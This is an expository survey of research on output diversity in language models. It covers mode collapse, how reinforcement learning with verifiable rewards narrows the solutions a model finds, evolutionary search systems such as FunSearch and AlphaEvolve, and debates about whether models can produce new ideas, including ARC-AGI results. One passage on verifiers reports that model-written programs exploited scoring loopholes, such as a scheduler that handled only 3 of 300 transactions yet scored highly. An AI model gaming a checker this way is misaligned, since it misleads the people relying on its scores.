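Fresh attempts also resemble each other when no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They used another model to turn each response into numbers representing its meaning, then compared these numbers to score how similar two responses were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, even at temperature 1. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto.

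In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two responses to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how similar people's answers would be.

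Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The others included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, so the models could still produce alternatives, though much less often. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Metaphors have no right answer, and comparing final answers in mathematics does not show which methods were used. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built ModeBench to address both problems. It is a set of tasks with many correct solutions, and its verifiers check whether an attempt is correct and identify which solution it is. In the algebra and arithmetic tasks, two attempts with the same answer count as different solutions if their steps differ. In graph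 colouring, where neighbouring points need different colours, each valid colouring is a solution.

They measure variety as the chance that two correct attempts use different solutions, or 1 − Σ q², where q is each solution's share of the correct attempts. A model whose correct attempts use one solution 90% of the time and another 10% scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18.

Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solved 99.1% of the problems on the first three levels, and their variety scores averaged 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.57, although it answered only 27% of its prompts. Making more attempts produced few additional solutions. On the hardest of these colouring problems, eight attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average of 1.16 different colourings, all valid. In the Python tasks, where solutions differ in the values they return, about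 500 attempts found between one and four of several hundred possible solutions.

The models were not penalized for repeating a correct solution here, so these figures show what they tend to produce, not the limit of what they could produce if asked. They do show that a large number of samples can contain only a few approaches. Combining attempts from two models covered more solutions than either model alone, because different models tended to repeat different solutions. This is more encouraging than the results on open-ended writing, where different models tended to produce similar text.

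### How training makes rare solutions rarer

Some of this concentration comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which makes a model's correct attempts more probable. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three versions of RLVR on five kinds of task, variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the versions.

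The verifier gives every correct solution the same reward, so the preference must come from sampling. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of attempts and by method B in 1%. In a group of eight training attempts, A appears at least once 83% of the time and B only 8%. Training therefore reinforces A much more often. As A becomes more probable, less probability is left for other methods, so B appears even less often. A method that never appears gets no reward. The next-token distributions also become sharper, so researchers describe the process as a loss of entropy.

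Some of the lost variety is only style. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that a trained version of Qwen3-4B began its answers to contest problems in 3.2 different ways per 16 attempts, compared with 15.6 before training. A standard opening phrase does no obvious harm, but *BODHI* (2026) found the same narrowing in mazes, where trained models explored less even among the valid moves. The RLVR model was more accurate than a model trained by distillation, but did worse than it once a program blocked all invalid moves.

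The narrowing hurts performance on problems where the model's most common method fails. If only method B works, and training lowers its share of attempts from 5% to 0.1%, pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 23%.

### The case that training adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this drawback in open models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, using 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test. The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points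 ahead with 128 attempts.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

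Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later.

The base models also solved most of the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not give it new ones. Distillation did widen coverage, since a DeepSeek student built on the same kind of base model solved more problems than that model at every k, presumably because its teacher's text contained methods that the base model lacked.

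Lower entropy explained only part of the loss in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so it can't restore a method that training has pushed far down that ranking.

At such large k, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even uniform guessing would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found that the base model had reasoned soundly on five of the six such problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. Their programming results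 are consistent with this, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Their broader claim, that every line of reasoning in the trained model already exists in the base model, has weaker support. It rests partly on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model. But this test used only two problems, and perplexity can be low even when a few important tokens are very unlikely. If a base model gives 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9 each, their perplexity is 1.11. If five of those tokens have a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.15, yet those five tokens would occur together about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

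The loss of coverage also depends on the training and the test. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms, every trained model was slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 on MATH-500, and three matched it or were marginally ahead of it on new competition problems. Later work has found the same general pattern in other models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

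### Problems that only the trained model solved

A model can solve fewer problems in total after training and still solve some that it couldn't before. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 problems and tracked its results on 976 new problems, with 256 attempts at each. The base model had failed to solve 265 of the new problems. After two passes, the model solved 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

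Chance explains some of these changes. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time, and would probably solve it in the next 256 without any training. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had a single correct attempt and only three had five or more, the number at which Chen, Zheng and colleagues consider luck an unlikely explanation. The evidence here that training took solutions away is stronger than the evidence that it added any, since the base model had at least five correct attempts on 32 of the 152 lost problems.

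They blame the losses on training for too long on problems the model can already solve. If one training attempt in eight is correct, the success rate is probably near 12.5%, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot improve its coverage but continues to sharpen the model. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. With no correct attempts to reinforce, this training only made the wrong ones less probable, which made other attempts more probable.

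A refined version of the method kept much of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and roughly matched the base model's pass@256 on three of four tests. On AIME 2025 it scored 63.3% against the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems. Developers can apparently avoid most of the loss in pass@256, but three problems are weak evidence that the method widens the range of problems a model can solve.

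In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe cite that claim in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small Transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so that they could check every step it took. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to finish within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

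On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Its earlier training had not shown these combined steps, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Reinforcement learning did not include the two hardest levels, so the model found these shortcuts on easier problems, where it sometimes succeeded, and then applied them to harder ones.

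Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the over-length problems even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, in 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a shortcut on seven of the nine circuits that tested it, although no training example had demonstrated or required that shortcut.

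The base model did not usually produce these shortcuts, and bad luck is unlikely to explain its failure in 1,024 attempts. But the problems were hard because they were long, so the base model might have solved many of them by its usual steps if it had a larger token limit. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can combine known steps into a procedure that the base model almost never writes, but they do not test whether it can add a step that the model lacks.

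### What the result depends on

A common form of RLVR scores each attempt against the average of its group, so if every attempt in a group fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts has only an 8% chance of including a success. Over 20 passes through the training problems, the chance of at least one success rises to 80%. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, it rises to only 1.6%. Longer training can therefore pick up some rare solutions, but not the rarest ones unless training on easier problems makes them more common first.

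*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from synthetic tasks. Reinforcement learning improved a model only if it already reached complete solutions some of the time; knowing all the individual steps was not enough. Once the researchers taught a model to combine steps, it began to reach full solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. The paper interprets the conflicting studies as observations of models with different starting abilities.

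Results from training with outside help also fit this. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a teacher's guidance to make 128 previously unsolvable problems usable for training, and matched or beat ordinary RLVR on 2,000 problems of mixed difficulty. The student did not find those solutions on its own.

The largest apparent exception to Yue and colleagues' result comes from agents. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, across several training algorithms and model families. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interacting with an environment might help a model surpass its base model.

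However, when a task has many steps, an agent that has only become more reliable can appear to have learned to solve new problems. Suppose a task takes 50 correct actions. An agent that gets each one right 90% of the time finishes in 0.5% of attempts, and one that gets each right 99% of the time finishes in about 60%. After 100 attempts, the weaker agent has only a 40% chance of having solved the task, while the stronger one is almost certain to have solved it, even though it may not have learned any new actions. Whether this explains the agents' results depends on which steps the base models got wrong.

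*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tries to separate these effects. It counts a problem as newly solved only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. This excludes problems the base model missed only because it ran out of tokens. The test is still lenient, because a base model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would get all eight wrong 43% of the time. Even so, the paper's subtitle describes the benefit of RL as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

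The loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues measured looks real for ordinary RLVR on single-answer problems in small and medium open models. Their explanation is too strict as a general rule, since reinforcement learning can build procedures that the base model hardly ever produces, provided the trained model has a starting point, such as partial success on easier problems. We don't know whether the same holds for frontier models. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish the versions from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't compare models before and after it.

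### What pass@k cannot show

All these coverage results count correct answers, which may not involve new ideas. A model might solve a problem for the first time by correctly applying a textbook method that it had previously carried out badly. This would raise pass@k without the model finding a new approach.

A model can reach the right answer despite mistakes in its work, as happened in one of the solutions that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning by a base model. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed approaches, the model set up a valid equation. It then added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals were 100 too low, so the mistakes cancelled when the model subtracted one from the other, and it got the right answer, 73. If it had made only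 one of the mistakes, its answer would have been wrong.

A model can also find a new approach without raising its pass@k. Suppose it finds an unusual and correct idea in 10% of its attempts but completes the calculation in only 2% of those. Its chance of a correct answer is then 0.2% per attempt, and it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If it did, the problem would count as out of reach, although the idea had appeared about 25 times. More training in routine algebra would help this model more than a wider search would.

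To see such cases, researchers have to identify the method used in each attempt, including the failed ones. A program could do this in the string-rewriting experiment because it had a list of all the rules. Written mathematics has no such list, so someone has to read the attempts and decide whether two arguments use the same idea.

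## How do search programs get varied attempts out of a model?

A language model's independent attempts at a problem tend to resemble each other. A search program makes the attempts differ by changing the prompt between them. The program is ordinary software that calls the model hundreds or even millions of times, scores each reply, and chooses which earlier replies go into the next prompt. Nearly all the evidence comes from problems that a computer can score, and the models used range from a small code-writing model of 2023 to commercial models of 2026.

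### One cycle of FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch set the pattern for later search programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, where the task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points.

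People supply a scoring program and a skeleton, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The model writes only the short function that sets the priorities. One cycle has six steps:

1. A store holds the working functions written so far, with their scores, in separate populations called islands.
2. FunSearch picks an island, then two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
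3. It puts both into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, as version 0 and version 1. It then adds the heading of a version 2.
4. The model continues the text by writing version 2.
5. The evaluator runs the new function. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid set. Otherwise the size of the cap set is its score.
6. The new function goes into the store.

FunSearch periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best functions from the surviving islands. In a single population, one early success could soon appear in every prompt. Separate islands give other ideas time to improve.

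The prompt relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern in the context, the same tendency that sustains a loop. Here the pattern is a series of improving versions, so continuing it means writing a different function. Each new pair also changes the context, so even greedy decoding could give varied results.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. At that rate, it would take about 80 runs to have a 90% chance of finding a set that large.

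### Why saving progress helps

Suppose a solution needs five improvements, and each has the same chance of appearing whenever the model tries for it. An independent attempt has to contain all five at once, while a search program that detects and keeps each improvement can look for them one at a time.

| Chance of each improvement | Independent attempts needed, on average | Attempts needed with saved progress, on average |
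|---|---|---|
| 9% | 170,000 | 56 |
| 1% | 10 billion | 500 |
| 0.01% | 10²⁰ | 50,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

In real searches, a change that raises the score can lead to a dead end, which is one reason to store many programs rather than only the current best.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, can edit whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved a function of 10 to 20 lines. It uses two Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. It also varies the prompt by randomly swapping in alternative wordings and by having the model write new instructions.

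AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the program behind its matrix results by making 15 changes to a standard algorithm. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

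AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch needed millions, but this comparison overstates how much less searching it does. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The model usually wrote programs that searched for a construction instead of building one directly, so a single reply could start a search through millions of candidates.

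Newer systems add stricter checking. AlphaProof Nexus has a model write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and sends it any error messages. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combine formal checking with teams of agents to improve algorithms for quantum computers.

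### Would random changes do as well?

*The boring truth about AlphaEvolve* points out that much of the system consists of well-known techniques from genetic programming, which long predates language models. Genetic programming changes and recombines programs and keeps the best ones. If new solutions come from this search rather than from the model, random changes should work about as well as the model's suggestions.

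The FunSearch team tested this on admissible sets, which are collections of vectors that help build large cap sets in higher dimensions. The target was a full set of 3,003 vectors. With Codey, a Google model trained on code, FunSearch found it in two of five runs, and a successful run took about two million programs. For comparison, the team also used a program that inserted, deleted and altered simple operations at random. Every random run levelled off at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs.

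The researchers gave the random version one advantage by adjusting its operations so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. However, it could make only a narrow range of changes, so a better-designed search without a model might have done better. The random version did better than the researchers expected, though it did not find the full set. They credit its performance to the skeleton and the evolutionary selection.

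*ReForge* (2026) similarly compares an evolutionary search with a language model at revising programs that choose the quality of streamed video. The search was slightly ahead after the first of four stages, scoring 1.770 to the model's 1.756. In the last two stages, none of the search's changes improved the program enough to pass the acceptance test. The model had a change accepted in the final stage of every repetition and finished with a small lead.

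The model's advantage also depends on the task. *Beyond Algorithm Evolution* (2025) compares an original optimisation algorithm with versions that a model had improved. Without the model's changes, the score fell from 99.78% to 63.13% on one problem, but only from 99.33% to 98.67% on another. This comparison removes both the model and the search, so it is weaker evidence of the model's advantage than the FunSearch test.

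A model can even narrow a search. In experiments on neural network design, *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) found that when the model did less of the planning, progress was slower at first but the later gains were larger. The paper's explanation is that the model's existing preferences no longer limited the search.

Adding a weaker model can counteract such preferences. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results from a mix of cheap and expensive models than from expensive ones alone, perhaps because the cheap models suggested different approaches. A cheap model alone beat the published record on one fairly easy problem for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls. It never reached the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

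### Would independent attempts do as well?

To measure how much the search contributes, researchers keep the model and remove the evolution. When the FunSearch team gave Codey only the original prompt each time, none of five runs found the full admissible set. The same happened when they used a single island and when they removed the skeleton. Five runs are too few to settle much, because a method that succeeds 40% of the time would still fail all five in 8% of cases. But the sets were also smaller on average than with the full method, and AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution on both problems Novikov and colleagues tested.

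Later comparisons are fairer to independent attempts. An evolutionary prompt contains old programs, so each attempt uses more tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, all with GPT-5-mini. One evolutionary attempt used about as many tokens as six independent ones. When both approaches had the same number of tokens and programs that cheated were removed, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task.

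In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%. The goal in this problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that a good program for this problem keeps improving with further edits, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. The evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison was made, so their lead might have grown with a larger budget.

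*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine mathematical problems at $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. For these problems, seeing varied earlier work may matter more than careful selection, although ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each.

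All three methods did badly on the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size. They reached at most 438 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap doesn't show how much evolution helped.

How people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, a change no search program had proposed, and the three cheaper methods all reached 0.3482.

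These results suggest that evolution helps most when a solution takes many small steps and each one measurably improves the score. A stronger model may also get further in a single attempt, leaving less for the search to add. This could explain why removing evolution seemed to hurt FunSearch more than it hurts newer systems, but the systems were also tested on different tasks.

### Search programs repeat themselves too

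An outer program can reduce repetition without eliminating it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs from four evolutionary systems and five models. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the program's ancestry. Lines that returned typically did so after five steps. The share of returning lines rose during 118 of the runs, perhaps partly because the stock of deleted lines kept growing. A returning line can serve a new purpose, so the figure does not mean that 30% of the ideas were old.

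The most common type of edit changed numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numbers with a standard optimisation method, using 24 tests per program. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the final score of the run they came from. The later part of such a run may therefore add few new ideas, even when its score keeps rising.

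They also returned to 36 points where a run had set a new best score, and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. So the prompt the search had built up made a fairly good program likely, but the record also depended on luck.

### Voting, criticism and records of failure

A simpler design runs several chains of thought in parallel and returns the most common answer. Gideoni and colleagues had search programs design elaborate sequences of model calls for AIME problems, and all the resulting designs did worse than a vote among five or ten answers. But voting tends to discard rare solutions. If 10% of the chains reach the right answer and 60% agree on the same wrong one, a large vote will almost certainly return the wrong one, whereas a program with a verifier needs only one correct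 chain.

In other systems, models judge each other's work. Daily AI Bites' *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves Decades-Old Math Problems* describes how several agents in AlphaProof Nexus share a collection of proof sketches. Other agents judge the sketches for plausibility and novelty and rank them with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The simplest version, a model with feedback from Lean, could also prove all nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved, though it cost more on the hardest. The researchers made this comparison after the full system had found the nine, so it doesn't show how many of all 353 problems the simple version would have solved.

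Keeping a record of failures is a more direct remedy for repetition. LEAF kept only the last failed attempt, but other systems keep more. *EPOCH* (2026) describes a search that keeps rejected paths available for later attempts, and *SeaEvo* (2026) describes one that stores strategies in words alongside the programs. But such records may not be enough. Of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, one writes down lessons in words and another rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones, yet deleted lines kept returning in both. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model which lines it has already deleted.

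### What a search program needs

A search program needs a verifier that is fast and hard to exploit. FunSearch was limited to tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can run tests for hours on many machines at once. Checking a proof by computer can also take too long. *h1* (2026), a paper on a theorem prover, reports that every attempt at one of six Erdős problems ran into Lean's time limits.

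A verifier with a loophole is worse than a slow one, because selection spreads the programs that exploit the loophole. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, one program seemed to schedule database transactions five times as well as the best independent attempt, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300. In the worst run, the search converged on a single worthless trick, which all of the 69 highest-scoring programs used.

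The score also has to reward partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. Counting the touching pairs would give no credit for moving two cylinders closer together, so the team based the score on distances instead. The search became faster and more successful. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that without a smooth score, a search tends to stall or exploit loopholes.

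Proofs are difficult for search programs because a checker normally accepts or rejects the whole proof, and a small edit can break a good one. *ProofEvolve* (2026) therefore splits a proof into smaller goals, selects partial proofs by the goals that the checker has accepted, and reuses the finished parts in later attempts.

Designing such scores takes expertise. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions.

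Finally, the model has to propose something useful now and then, and whether it does can depend on a small hint. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in a finite grid, and it did not reach the best known size. When they ran it again and mentioned only that this size was possible, it improved immediately and eventually found several different sets of that size. The model could already write the necessary programs, but the first search had not found them.

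## Is there a reason in principle why language models could not find new approaches?

A search program finds nothing if the model never proposes a useful idea. Several researchers have argued that a language model cannot propose a truly new one, because of how it learns or how it writes. For such an argument to rule out discovery by search, the probability of a new idea must be zero, or so low that no realistic search would succeed. If new ideas are only rare, enough sampling will eventually find one, provided a checker can recognise it.

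### Can a text predictor only recombine?

The most familiar argument is that language models cannot produce a new approach because developers train them to predict text that people have written. On this argument, their output can only rearrange what that text contains, and a new approach is not in it. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*, reports a related claim by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that current models cannot make the intellectual leap to a new idea.

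What this excludes depends on the kind of novelty. Boden, who separated ideas new to a person from ideas new to history, also distinguished three ways of reaching new ideas. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes her definitions. Combinational creativity links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities whose rules stay fixed. Transformational creativity changes or drops a rule. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) cites move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo as exploratory, because the move was startling but legal. Its examples of transformational creativity include relativity and non-Euclidean geometry, which gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

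*On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) applies the scheme to language models. It concludes that models trained only on given distributions of text can at most combine and explore, and that the training methods of the time could not lead to transformation. This conclusion still allows for many new approaches, since using a technique from one field on a question in another is combination, and FunSearch found its record cap set by exploring within fixed rules.

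Whether the argument rules out even transformation depends on how large the recombined pieces are. If they are words and symbols, every published proof is a recombination, including the first papers on non-Euclidean geometry, and the argument rules out nothing. If they are whole methods, the argument does rule out new methods, but it then needs evidence that models store and reuse only whole methods, which training on text does not imply. To predict what follows "48,217 + 9,356 =", a model that has never seen this sum has to carry out some form of addition. The small Transformer that learned to rewrite strings of letters also used combined steps that none of its training examples had shown.

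The sentence "suppose that several parallel lines pass through the point" also consists of ordinary words, and a language model gives it some probability. Seeing that the supposition deserves fifty pages of work is much harder than writing the sentence, and the recombination argument does not address whether a model could do that. *Universe of Thoughts* treats transformation as a search operation that changes the assumptions defining an acceptable solution, so a developer can at least ask a model to attempt this kind of change.

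The premise about training is also out of date. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not a person would have written it, although researchers disagree about how much this training adds to what a model can do.

*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects to Boden's categories themselves, arguing that she built them around human creators and that labelling AI output as combination or exploration mainly reassures people that AI is only a tool. It also raises the question of whether a machine can intend or be surprised by its own ideas. The answer affects whether to call a model creative, but not whether a proof it produces is correct and new.

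The best evidence for the argument is the inequality whose bound improved most when Gideoni and colleagues, rather than a search program, widened the problem. However, people had also written the scoring program, so the searches may not have been free to redefine the problem. A fairer test would let models restate problems as they liked. The argument would mostly fail if they regularly found restatements that led to new results, and would be much stronger if they kept to the original statement even with large budgets.

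### Chollet's argument from stored patterns

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize, makes a more testable argument. He argues that a model's skills are patterns learned in training, and that it handles a task by retrieving a pattern that nearly fits and adapting it. If the task needs a pattern unlike any of the stored ones, the model fails, and making it larger only lets it store more patterns. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his complaint that the focus on ever-larger models made it harder to distinguish memorised skill from general intelligence. According to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he prefers to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer builds a program that fits the examples it is given.

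Many experts shared his doubts about scale. The same post cites a March 2025 report for which an AI society surveyed 475 experts. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and introduced a test now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. In one puzzle that Willison (2024) reproduces, the rule is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue. Because each puzzle has its own rule, a stored solution should not help.

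For several years the results fitted the argument. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", in a statement that Willison quotes.

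The later versions were meant to be harder for AI and still easy for people. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format and asked solvers to combine rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Scores on all three have risen steeply:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 |
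| ARC-AGI-2 competition | 24%, best entry of 2025 | 91.25%, best entry of 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.51%, best model at launch, March 2026 | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's own harness | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |

The December 2026 figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen's system won on ARC-AGI-2, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that it won the first Grand Prize. No one had won that prize the year before. Because Chen built the system for the competition, its score is evidence about what a purpose-built system can do. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are better evidence about general language models.

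Those scores measure efficiency as well as success. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is the number of actions in the human baseline divided by the number the model took, with the result squared. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. One that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score 7.7%, almost exactly what GPT-5.6 Sol got in July 2026. A low score can therefore mean that a model cannot solve the games or that it solves them inefficiently, perhaps by repeating useless moves.

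Some of the low scores came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness that made a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Part of this rise came from rerunning any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result, but a second try could hardly account for most of the 82 points.

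By September, a model was doing something similar without that harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote down the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This looks a lot like the program synthesis that Chollet thought necessary. He may have been right that new tasks require this ability but wrong to expect language models to lack it.

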